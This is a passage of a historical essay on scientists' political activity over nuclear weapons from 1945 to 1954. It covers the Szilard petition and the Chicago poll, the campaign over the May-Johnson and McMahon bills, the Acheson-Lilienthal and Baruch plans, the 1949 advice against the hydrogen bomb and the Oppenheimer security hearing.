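The revisions made the petition easier to sign. A chemist who would accept the bombing of Japan as a last resort could support the final text without condemning the Air Forces. Szilard told Compton on 19 July that some signers even favoured using the bomb early, because a delay might look like an attempt to hide it and make other countries distrustful. Still, the final text drew only eleven more signatures than the draft.

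The final request was also modest enough that the government could claim to have met it. On 26 July the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, which set out surrender terms and promised Japanese soldiers a return to peaceful lives at home. Japan's prime minister publicly dismissed it. The declaration did not address the emperor's future, so it is debatable whether the terms were "in detail". But neither version of the petition had mentioned the emperor or asked for a warning about the new weapon.

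### How many people signed

Counts of the final petition differ because Szilard collected the signatures on nine separate copies. Szilard himself usually gave the number as 67, which also appears on a receipt kept with his file copy of *A Petition to the President of the United States*. Gest quotes a published collection of Szilard's papers that gives 68, and Kirstein cites another writer who gives 69. The list in the National Archives contains 70 names, including Szilard's, and that is the best figure. (One transcription of it numbers two people 54 and nobody 55, but the total is correct.)

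Kirstein also found two writers who say the petition had 155 signatures. They probably also counted the signatures on two Oak Ridge petitions, which had 18 and 67.

The physicist Eugene Wigner and the director of the biology division signed the petition in Chicago, as did many junior chemists and research assistants. Of the seven scientists who wrote the Franck Report, Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed, but Franck and the other four did not.

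### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Wigner took the draft to Clinton Laboratories, the research centre at Oak Ridge, where scientists wrote two petitions of their own. Eighteen people signed the first, dated 13 July. They supported Szilard but replaced his last paragraph with one asking for "convincing warnings" that a new weapon would be used if Japan refused to surrender. They also wanted the allies to share responsibility for using it.

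The second petition had at least 67 signers, among them Howard Gest, then a young member of the chemistry division. He found his signature in the National Archives in 1989. The signers asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon's power before using it "without restriction", and to give Japan time to consider. Their request went further than Szilard's petition and was closer to the Franck Report. More people might have signed, but the Army stopped circulation of Szilard's petition at Oak Ridge because its wording implied that a usable bomb existed.

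Others at Oak Ridge were angry with Szilard. In a counterpetition, the chemist George Parker and his colleague D. S. Ballantine accused him of endangering the project's security and spoke for people with sons and daughters at the front. In a separate letter to Compton on 16 July, Parker argued that an impressive victory would help American diplomats "tame the present hard-booted Russian ego". Byrnes had made much the same argument to Szilard in May.

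The petition failed at Los Alamos. Szilard had asked the physicist Edward Teller for help, and Teller declined in a letter of early July, *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945). He wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, because the work was so terrible that no protest would save the scientists' souls. He did not believe that anyone could outlaw one particular weapon. He thought the only hope was to abolish war, and for that people had to learn the facts, so "actual combat use might even be the best thing". He also denied that "the accident that we worked out this dreadful thing" entitled scientists to a voice in how it was used.

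Teller later gave a different account. He said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition by arguing that scientists had no business meddling in politics, and that he was ashamed to have given in. Both accounts can be true, since Teller may have taken the arguments in his letter from Oppenheimer. But the letter reads as though Teller believed them, and the historian Martin Sherwin, whom Gest cites, found evidence that the two men had never disagreed on the matter. If Oppenheimer did give that advice, he did not follow it himself, as he had just advised the Interim Committee to use the bomb.

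### The poll

Compton wanted a wider sample of opinion than the petition could give him, so he asked Farrington Daniels, who ran the laboratory under him, to take a poll. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) describes how Daniels gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them individually to some of the people in their groups. Each voter put the number of the preferred option in an envelope. Daniels did not poll the Argonne Laboratory or the Patent Division. He received 150 ballots, from about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff.

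| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way militarily "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender at minimum human cost" to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give "a military demonstration in Japan", then a "renewed opportunity for surrender before full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an "experimental demonstration in this country, with representatives of Japan present", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
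| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons, but make public experimental demonstration of their effectiveness" | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the development of the weapons as secret as possible and "refrain from using them in this war" | 3 | 2% |

Only 19 voters, those who chose the last two options, opposed any military use during the war, and only 23 were willing to leave the method entirely to military judgment. Most of the argument since has been about the second option, because "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing an isolated naval base or a city full of war workers.

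Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, added the first two options together and concluded that 61% of the scientists favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News and World Report* added the second and third options and reported that 72% favoured a demonstration followed by another chance to surrender. Both sums are correct, and both include the scientists who chose the second option, who were willing to see the first bomb dropped on Japan but wanted the United States to stop afterwards and let Japan reconsider.

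The wording fits the magazine's reading better, because the option contrasts a demonstration with "full use", so voters presumably meant something less than the destruction of a city. Nichols overstated the result when he told Groves in July 1945 that the poll showed support for "the present plans". Those plans were for a surprise attack, and the order to the air force provided for more bombs as soon as they were ready, without a pause for Japan to respond.

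The poll cannot show how much support the petition had. None of the five options mentioned publishing the surrender terms, Szilard's main demand, and a signer could have chosen the second, third or fourth without contradicting the petition.

The date of the poll is uncertain. Daniels's memorandum, in the version now online, gives "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. The rare-book dealer Ptak (2008) places the poll before the first atomic test on 16 July. Thursday 12 July fits the weekday and that order of events, and a copyist could easily have misread a 2 as an 8. If the poll took place on 12 July, the scientists voted before anyone knew that the bomb worked, and five days before Szilard finished his final text.

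### Why Truman did not see the petition

Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the White House, but colleagues pressed him to use official channels. On 19 July he reluctantly gave it to Compton in an envelope addressed to the President, and asked that it be opened only by someone authorised to open the President's mail. He later made fun of this decision in a short story, "My Trial as a War Criminal", in which Russian occupiers try him for his part in the bomb. He offers the petition in his defence, but the prosecutor has it struck from the record because Szilard should have known better than to send it through Groves.

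Compton commented on the petition in a memorandum to Nichols on 24 July, and Nichols forwarded the papers to Groves on 25 July. The Army issued the order for the atomic attacks that day, according to its official history, *Manhattan*. Groves's office delivered the papers to Stimson's office on 1 August, and Stimson's assistant George Harrison put them in a secret file.

Nichols had recommended sending the papers to Truman "with the proper comments". He thought this would make it easier to control scientists with political ideas and keep them to approved channels. Groves held the papers for a week, but Stimson's office made the final decision not to forward them. Captain Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, recorded the reasons in a memorandum of May 1946, which Gest reproduces: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their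 views through the Scientific Panel, and the President was out of the country.

The first reason was true. The second was weak, because the Panel had given its advice before the petition existed and had rejected a demonstration. Arneson also wrongly described the petition as a request not to use the bomb in the war at all.

Truman's absence at the Potsdam conference in Germany was not much of an obstacle either. *Manhattan* records that Harrison cabled Stimson there on 21 July about whether to bomb Kyoto. Stimson consulted Truman and replied two days later. Gest notes that Stimson had returned on 30 July, contrary to some accounts that he was still in Europe when the petition reached his office.

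Delivering the petition promptly would probably have changed nothing. Gest thinks the project had too much momentum by then for a last-minute appeal to stop it, and Szilard said in 1960 that he had not expected the petition to affect events. But officials denied Truman the chance to read what the signers had asked him to consider.

### Groves's treatment of Szilard

On 4 July, the day Szilard assured his colleagues that they risked only displeasure, Groves sought evidence against him by writing to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, who had once employed Szilard at Oxford. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Dannen, 1995) reproduces the letter, in which Groves asked what Szilard and Cherwell had discussed in Washington in May 1943. If Szilard had revealed secrets, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act.

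Cherwell's reply did not help Groves. Cherwell remembered Szilard's security as "good to the point of brusqueness". When Cherwell had asked about a point that came out of their work at Oxford, Szilard had refused to discuss it because he now worked for the American government. Szilard had talked mostly about how to prevent an arms race.

Groves did not mention the petition in his letter, and he had disliked Szilard since long before it, so the inquiry may not have been a direct response to the petition. But it shows that a critic inside the project could be investigated even when he had kept its secrets.

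Two Army lists, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, sort the other signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the list of names, infers that the Army used these lists to retaliate. Kirstein, however, sees continued surveillance but no evidence of a purge. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few signers worked on weapons after the war, because many could not get security clearance and others did not want to do such work. It is hard to tell from this how many were harmed because they signed.

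After Hiroshima, Szilard told the Manhattan Project that he intended to publish the petition. Groves had it reclassified as secret. When Szilard asked for a written reason, an officer sent him a three-page letter, also stamped "Secret". The officer supposed Groves did not want readers to conclude that there had been dissension in the project, which might have slowed the work. The Army let the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* print the Franck Report in 1946, but Szilard's own copy of the petition remained classified until July 1957.

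## The atomic scientists' campaign for control of atomic energy, 1945 to 1947

From the autumn of 1945, scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project campaigned publicly for control of atomic energy. The Franck Report and the Szilard petition had been secret documents. The scientists wanted civilians rather than the Army to run atomic energy in the United States, and they wanted international control so that no country would build bombs. They won most of what they wanted at home in the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, but by the end of that year United Nations negotiations over international control were deadlocked.

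### From the laboratories to Washington

Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations after the bombings, but for two months they kept quiet in public. Drueding's *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004) recounts that Szilard said the War Department had asked them to exercise "the greatest possible reserve". They began to speak out after 3 October, when the government's May-Johnson bill on atomic energy reached Congress. By the end of the month, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Early in 1946 it became the Federation of American Scientists. The federation's *Striving For A Safer World Since 1945* attributes the change to a wish for broader support.

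The scientists' organisation was small. SNAC's archive record *Federation of American Scientists* describes it as a union of seven associations. Drueding finds the membership of the early site groups hard to estimate, and her best clue is a petition from the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge that reportedly had more than a hundred signatures. The Washington office had one secretary, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

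Most members were young working scientists. Of the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November 1945, only six were 35 or older. The chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon were among the movement's prominent leaders, but Conant and the four members of the wartime Scientific Panel, all of whom already advised the government, stayed out. The younger scientists had no such access, which probably helps explain why they appealed to the public.

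The atomic scientists told the public that there was no atomic secret and no defence against the bomb. Rabinowitch and two colleagues made both points in the headline of an article in *Life* on 29 October 1945 (cited in Wang, *A State of Rumor*, 2016). Many Americans imagined a single secret that spies could steal. The scientists replied that the basic physics was already in print, and that building a bomb also took expertise, industry and money, which another large country could find.

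Rabinowitch's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published longer arguments. In July 1946 it printed the American and Soviet proposals for international control in the same issue. Drueding considers the 1946 essay collection *One World or None* the movement's greatest educational effort. The movement also often asked for money by letter and telegram, and from 1946 Einstein chaired a fundraising body, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. In an appeal that year he wrote that "a new type of thinking is essential if mankind is to survive".

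### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

War Department lawyers had drafted the May-Johnson bill with the Interim Committee, and Truman urged Congress to pass it. The bill would have created an Atomic Energy Commission with sole custody of raw materials, plants, patents and technical information. An administrator and a deputy would have held great power, and in some circumstances the President could have given both posts to military officers. People who broke the security rules would have faced prison and fines of up to $100,000. The museum gives the maximum prison term as five years, but *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb* gives it as ten.

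Representative Andrew May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October, at which Groves and Vannevar Bush spoke for the bill. Scientists including Szilard, Condon and Urey called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". They lobbied members of Congress and won over the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large trade union federation. Edward Levi, a law professor at Chicago, helped the scientists there make their case. May gave way and held a second day of hearings on 18 October, when Szilard and Herbert Anderson of the Met Lab testified that the bill would keep young scientists out of the field.

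The movement did not represent everyone who had worked on the bomb. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence accepted the bill, and Bush and Conant supported it. The younger scientists also had a personal stake in defeating it, since they could have gone to prison for the kind of exchange of information on which scientific careers depend. They may have been right about the bill, but given that stake, their opposition is weak evidence of how much they feared atomic war.

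Some of their arguments were also tactical. In August 1945 the government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the project made the bomb. Groves supported its release, partly to define what people could discuss in public. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, write that Szilard, a critic of secrecy, then tried to discredit the military's management by complaining that the report gave important information to the Soviets. The complaint had some basis, because the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. But it was hard to reconcile with the claim that there was no secret to give away.

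### What the McMahon Act changed

The May-Johnson bill stalled in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut then chaired a special committee, advised by Condon, that spent weeks learning nuclear physics from scientists. On 20 December he introduced his own bill, under which five full-time civilian commissioners would control the production of fissionable material and keep custody of the bombs. Groves objected to civilian custody of the bombs, the small role for the military and what he considered weak security.

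In February 1946 the press reported that Soviet spies were operating in Canada and the United States. Groves may have been the source of the story. Public opinion shifted towards the military, and according to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman refused to support civilian control. The Senate kept the civilian commission but added a Military Liaison Committee, and the final bill let the President order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Truman signed it on 1 August, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

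The scientists gained much less on secrecy. The National WWII Museum credits them with relaxing the restrictions on sharing knowledge, but the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* allowed the death penalty for disclosing restricted atomic data with intent to injure the United States. This maximum penalty was harsher than the prison terms they had protested in October 1945.

Historians give the scientists much of the credit for civilian control. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, attributes the defeat of the May-Johnson bill to the view, pressed particularly by the scientists, that it gave the military too much power. A legal scholar wrote in 1948 that the scientists had become "a major political factor" in the legislation. Senator Arthur Vandenberg helped them by holding up the bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre. The War Department's decision to send the bill to Congress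 without the usual review by other agencies, which surprised many people, also helped.

The civilian commission went on to make bombs for the United States, and the American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The fight for civilian control also took up American scientists' time. In 1946, according to the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, they put far more energy into it than into analysing their government's plans for international control.

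### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, so the United States needed a proposal to present to it. In January Byrnes, now Secretary of State, set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary. The committee brought in five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Oppenheimer, the only physicist among them, taught his colleagues the science and wrote much of the plan. He included many of the movement's ideas, although he had not joined it.

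*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes more than seven weeks of nearly full-time work, with visits to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Byrnes acknowledged in the foreword to the official edition (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*) that the report was mainly the consultants' work.

The Franck committee's plan had relied on inspectors to watch national mines and stocks. The consultants concluded that inspection was not enough. If countries could own uranium plants, an inspector would have to prove that a legal plant was serving an illegal purpose. The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own all the raw materials and carry out every "dangerous" activity, meaning any with a military application. Any national plant doing such work would then be a violation in itself. The Authority would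 also do its own research on weapons, since its staff would otherwise know too little to recognise new threats.

Countries could still run power stations and research reactors on "denatured" fuel. The Authority would mix the uranium or plutonium with another isotope (a form of the same element with a different atomic weight) to make it useless for bombs. Isotopes are chemically almost identical, so separating them would be difficult. The Authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so no country would gain a great advantage by seizing those on its territory. The United States would hand over its materials and facilities in stages, and could keep its plants running until the Authority existed.

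Denaturing was the plan's weakest part, even though the builders' expertise should have helped most there. The consultants admitted that a skilled country could remove the denaturant, but they still relied on denaturing. Other scientists and Groves soon called it impractical, and they were right. The consultants also left open whether the existing American bombs would be destroyed or go to the United Nations, a question that divided supporters of international control.

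### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. The appointment upset the scientists and caught them unprepared. Baruch picked friends who knew little about atomic energy as his advisers, and he refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. On 14 June he told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005).

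OSTI's *International control* identifies only one major change that Baruch made to the consultants' plan, which concerned enforcement. The consultants had said nothing about penalties, to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could block with a veto in the Security Council. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he also left mining and refining to private industry and wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

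Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that began with American disarmament.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | International ownership of raw materials and dangerous plants | International control of dangerous plants; private mining and refining | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| Punishment | Not specified | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
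| Security Council veto | Not specified | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |
| American bombs | Staged handover, with the bombs' fate left open | Given up late in the process | Destroyed within three months |

Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which was probably the wrong issue. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and a country could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, had a better objection. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to go on with the deal.

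The commission adopted Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, so the vote achieved nothing. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer was asking Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) dates the formal admission of stalemate to May 1948 and the suspension of the talks to November 1949, after the first Soviet test.

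### Why the talks failed

The simplest explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which he nevertheless approved, in November 1946, a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Weeks earlier, a Soviet scientist had warned that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center reads Stalin's approval as an effort to look reasonable rather than a sign he wanted a deal. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

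Other writers put more of the blame on Washington. Wu criticises American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Many officials also saw no need to hurry. From November 1945 Groves usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, and Truman expected a long American monopoly largely because of him. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

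Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet military secrets to a rival that already had the bomb, a problem that better diplomacy might not have solved. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes could have produced the failure by itself. Given the strong evidence on Stalin, the original Acheson-Lilienthal plan would probably have failed too, though Baruch's terms made it easier for him to refuse.

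None of these explanations depends on the Franck Report's claim about lost trust. The bombing of Hiroshima sped up the Soviet bomb project, but a successful demonstration might have had the same effect, because it would also have shown Stalin that the bomb worked.

### How people judged the campaigners

Building the bomb had given the scientists great prestige. The historian Jessica Wang, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, writes that the thirty or so scientists who went to Washington in late 1945 "built influence in excess of their numbers". The press was interested but not always respectful. TIME's *The Atomic Age* said that they behaved "as if they were the world's guilty men" and that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

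Polls suggest that the public agreed with the scientists more about the danger than about the remedy. In September 1945 about 90% of Americans thought other countries would soon build the bomb, yet about 70% opposed sharing the secret. The scientists had little to do with the first figure, since they were still keeping quiet. In October 67% wanted the great powers and other countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% supported international control through the Security Council, the kind of authority that might enforce such an agreement.

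Officials often called the scientists naive. The diplomat George Kennan met some of them in August 1946 and reported that politically they were "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after a meeting in which Oppenheimer spoke of having blood on his hands. The criticism had some basis in politics, because few of the scientists knew much about Stalin or Congress. But they had estimated the length of the American monopoly far more accurately than Groves, who had access to more secret information than any of them. Kennan hoped that diplomacy, conflict or a Soviet collapse might halt the Soviet bomb, but none did, and the scientists didn't get the treaty they hoped for either.

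Critics also objected to the scientists' use of fear. The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the scientists had helped create a mood that others later used to win support for American nuclear superiority. In a 1947 poll, most Americans thought atomic bombs made war less likely but were also willing to start an atomic war. This fits Boyer's argument but doesn't show that the scientists caused these attitudes, since Soviet conduct and the spy stories also frightened people. Groves shocked a hearing in 1945 by saying that an atomic war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties.

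The FBI was watching the Federation of American Scientists by 1946. The Federation's account, *The Early FAS and the FBI*, draws on files that Wang and other researchers obtained. People passed reports of the Federation's meetings to the Bureau, and the Navy sent one of its own scientists, reluctantly, to join the San Francisco chapter and inform on it. The FBI found no evidence that Communists dominated the Federation or that its policies favoured them. Even so, Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, later asked whether the government had considered listing the Federation as subversive, because it seemed to oppose official policy on several points.

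In the summer of 1946 the National Committee for Atomic Information, the movement's educational arm, fired its head, Daniel Melcher. Drueding concludes from FBI documents that the committee wanted to remove any possible Communist influence, though it gave other reasons. That year, rumours that the House Un-American Activities Committee would investigate scientists at Oak Ridge weakened those scientists' support for international control.

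In March 1948 the same House committee called Condon, by then director of the National Bureau of Standards, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Nobody proved anything against him, but the distrust lasted for the rest of his career. The physicist Robert Vought had to defend his loyalty at a 1948 hearing, much of which concerned his part in a 1945 seminar series on fission. The Atomic Energy Commission cleared him in February 1949, after he had accepted a job elsewhere. Some of those under suspicion had belonged to left-wing groups before the war, so it is hard to tell how much taking part in the campaign harmed them.

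Critics had long told the campaigners to keep to scientific facts, and the campaigners had replied that the bomb made the politics of atomic energy their business too. By the late 1940s they had become more cautious, and the movement was telling members in its memos to separate their political opinions from their scientific statements.

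## The advice against the hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing

In October 1949 a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government not to develop the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms. The committee argued that nobody should build it, unlike the scientists of 1945, who had argued over how to use a bomb that was nearly finished. As official advisers, its members could easily reach the people who would decide. President Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb anyway in January 1950. Four years later the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, after a hearing on charges that included his advice on the hydrogen bomb.

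### The report of October 1949

The General Advisory Committee advised the Atomic Energy Commission on scientific matters. Its chairman, Oppenheimer, had recommended using the atomic bomb in 1945 and helped write the plan for international control in 1946. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the Commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the "super".

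Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October. Besides Oppenheimer, they were the physicists Enrico Fermi, I. I. Rabi and Lee DuBridge, the metallurgist Cyril Smith, James Conant of Harvard, Oliver Buckley of Bell Telephone Laboratories and Hartley Rowe, an engineer at the United Fruit Company. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, one of the seven scientists behind the Franck Report, was in Sweden.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) did not object to nuclear weapons as such. In its report, it first called for studies of how to produce more fissionable material and for more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use. It also favoured "boosters", which use a small amount of fusion to make a fission bomb more powerful.

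In the super, a fission bomb would have to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, almost certainly with the help of tritium, a rarer form that ignites more easily. Nobody knew whether this would work. The committee thought theory could not settle the question and that no experiment short of exploding a device would help much. It might take many tests even to show that a design was hopeless. Still, the committee gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of success within five years. The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb within that time, in November 1952, according to Time's *THE ATOM*.

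Once a hydrogen bomb could be ignited, its explosion could be made as large as desired by adding deuterium, which was cheap. The committee expected a version that aircraft could carry to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and to damage hundreds of square miles. Smaller hydrogen bombs were possible but would have no economic advantage over fission bombs. The committee objected on moral grounds largely because the weapon seemed worth building only at a size that would destroy whole cities, and using it would therefore kill civilians on a vast scale.

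All eight opposed an all-out effort to develop the super and wanted the government to declassify enough about it to explain its policy to the public. They disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the weapon. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment. They wrote that a super "might become a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced, and that the United States could set an example by holding back and so place some limits on the destructiveness of war.

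Fermi and Rabi wrote a separate statement in stronger language, calling the super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the President to tell the world that starting to develop it was wrong on ethical grounds, and to invite other nations to pledge not to build one. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would very probably detect a test. But they were less absolute than their colleagues about renouncing the weapon, since they would have made American restraint depend on the Soviet response.

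### The case for going ahead

Some of the strongest supporters of the hydrogen bomb were also builders. Time's *National Affairs* reports that Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez decided to push for it soon after the Soviet test. Edward Teller had worked on fusion weapons during the war, and he told Szilard in 1945 that he saw no chance of outlawing one particular weapon. Teller and Lawrence both had a professional interest in a large programme, but that does not make their argument about the Soviet Union wrong.

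On 25 November, Lewis Strauss, a former banker and one of the five commissioners, wrote to Truman that it was unwise to renounce unilaterally any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to possess. He asked for the super to be developed at the highest priority (*Letter to President Harry S Truman*, 1949). Two days earlier, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) had told the Secretary of Defense that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that military planners needed to know whether it could work. Supporters saw no moral difference between developing the super and developing any other weapon.

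The committee's majority had tried to answer the military argument in advance. They wrote that American work on the super would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its many atomic bombs. This was a serious reply, since a country that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from a bigger bomb. But it did not address how allies and rivals might behave if only Stalin had the super.

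The majority also thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would have the weapon within ten years. This was too optimistic, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion in August 1953. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have followed an American example of restraint, but his conduct in the talks on international control gives little reason to think he would have.

Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the Commission would continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter that day to the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950), he ordered the Commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible, at a pace to be agreed with the Department of Defense. The order was less cautious than it sounds, because the committee had already explained that the only way to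 find out was to build and explode a device.

Truman's letter also restricted further official statements about the weapon, although the committee had wanted a public explanation. On 12 February, Oppenheimer criticised this secrecy on Eleanor Roosevelt's broadcast discussion programme. He saw "grave danger" in basing such decisions on secret facts, because even wise officials needed debate and criticism to judge well.

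### The design of 1951

In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design. The old one relied mainly on heat from a fission bomb to ignite the deuterium. In the Teller-Ulam design, radiation from the fission bomb first compresses a separate container of fusion fuel, which then burns much more easily.

This removed most of Oppenheimer's technical objections. At the 1954 hearing he testified that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that" (transcript in Polenberg, ed., 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). He said the remaining problems were the military, political and human ones of what to do with the weapon.

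Oppenheimer's change of mind is hard to explain if the 1949 report was mainly a moral stand, because a design that worked increased the danger to civilians and should have strengthened the majority's moral objection. Truman's decision explains part of the change, since by 1951 the government had settled whether to try to build the bomb. But before the 1949 meeting, Oppenheimer had written privately to Conant that he was unsure "the miserable thing" would work, yet that it "would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", as Polenberg also records. He worried more that the country would come to depend on it for its safety. The report he signed nine days later took a more absolute position.

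A letter to *Science* magazine, *OPPENHEIMER*, argues that Oppenheimer never opposed the hydrogen bomb, only Teller's early design. His support for boosters and his reaction in 1951 fit this view, but the statement he signed objected to any weapon of unlimited power, whatever its design.

### The charges

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but stayed on as a consultant. By then he had made enemies by recommending small battlefield weapons, better air defences and more openness about the arms race. The Air Force, which wanted bigger bombs and the aircraft to deliver them, disliked his advice on weapons and defences. Strauss disliked his call for openness, and had also felt humiliated in 1949 when Oppenheimer dismissed his objections to exporting radioactive isotopes. The online chronology *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* describes how Strauss, who became the Commission's chairman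 in mid-1953, repeatedly told President Eisenhower not to trust Oppenheimer.

That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The FBI thought Borden had distorted some of the facts but still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information.

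On 23 December Kenneth Nichols, the Commission's general manager, sent Oppenheimer the charges. Nichols had forwarded the Szilard petition in 1945, when he was Groves's deputy. Most of the allegations in *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (1953) concerned Communist friends, relatives and organisations, mainly before and during the war. Army and Commission officials had known about most of these when they cleared him.

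The Chevalier incident damaged Oppenheimer most at the hearing. In late 1942 or early 1943, his friend Haakon Chevalier told him of a way to pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused but did not report the approach for months. When he did, he told security officers a false story to protect Chevalier, whom he named only after Groves ordered him to.

The last group of charges was about the hydrogen bomb. Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed it in 1949 on moral, technical and political grounds and had continued to oppose it after Truman's decision. He also accused Oppenheimer of sending the committee's reports to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against the project, persuading other scientists not to work on it and slowing its development. Eisenhower contradicted the charge of delay in April 1954, when he told reporters there had been none.

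Strauss and Nichols hoped Oppenheimer would resign quietly, since his consultancy would expire on 30 June 1954 anyway. He asked for a hearing instead. In *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him* (1954), he wrote that he did not want to keep advising a government that did not need him, but would not accept that he was unfit for public service.

### The hearing

A three-member board heard the case in secret from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president and former Secretary of the Army, chaired it. The other members were Thomas Morgan, a retired businessman, and Ward Evans, a chemistry professor.

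The procedure favoured the Commission. According to the same chronology, Strauss chose the board himself, and the FBI tapped the telephones of Oppenheimer and his lawyers and sent Strauss reports on their plans. Roger Robb, the trial lawyer who presented the case against Oppenheimer, spent a week before the hearing going through the files with the board. Robb got his security clearance in eight days. Oppenheimer's lawyers at first decided not to request clearance, and when they did in late March, the Commission did not process the request in time. Robb could therefore surprise Oppenheimer with documents his lawyers had never seen.

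Physics Today's *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954) counts 38 witnesses besides Oppenheimer and his wife. Thirty did not consider him a security risk, five did, and nobody asked the other three for their view. Only Borden questioned Oppenheimer's loyalty. Groves, Conant, Fermi and Rabi all testified at the request of Oppenheimer's lawyers.

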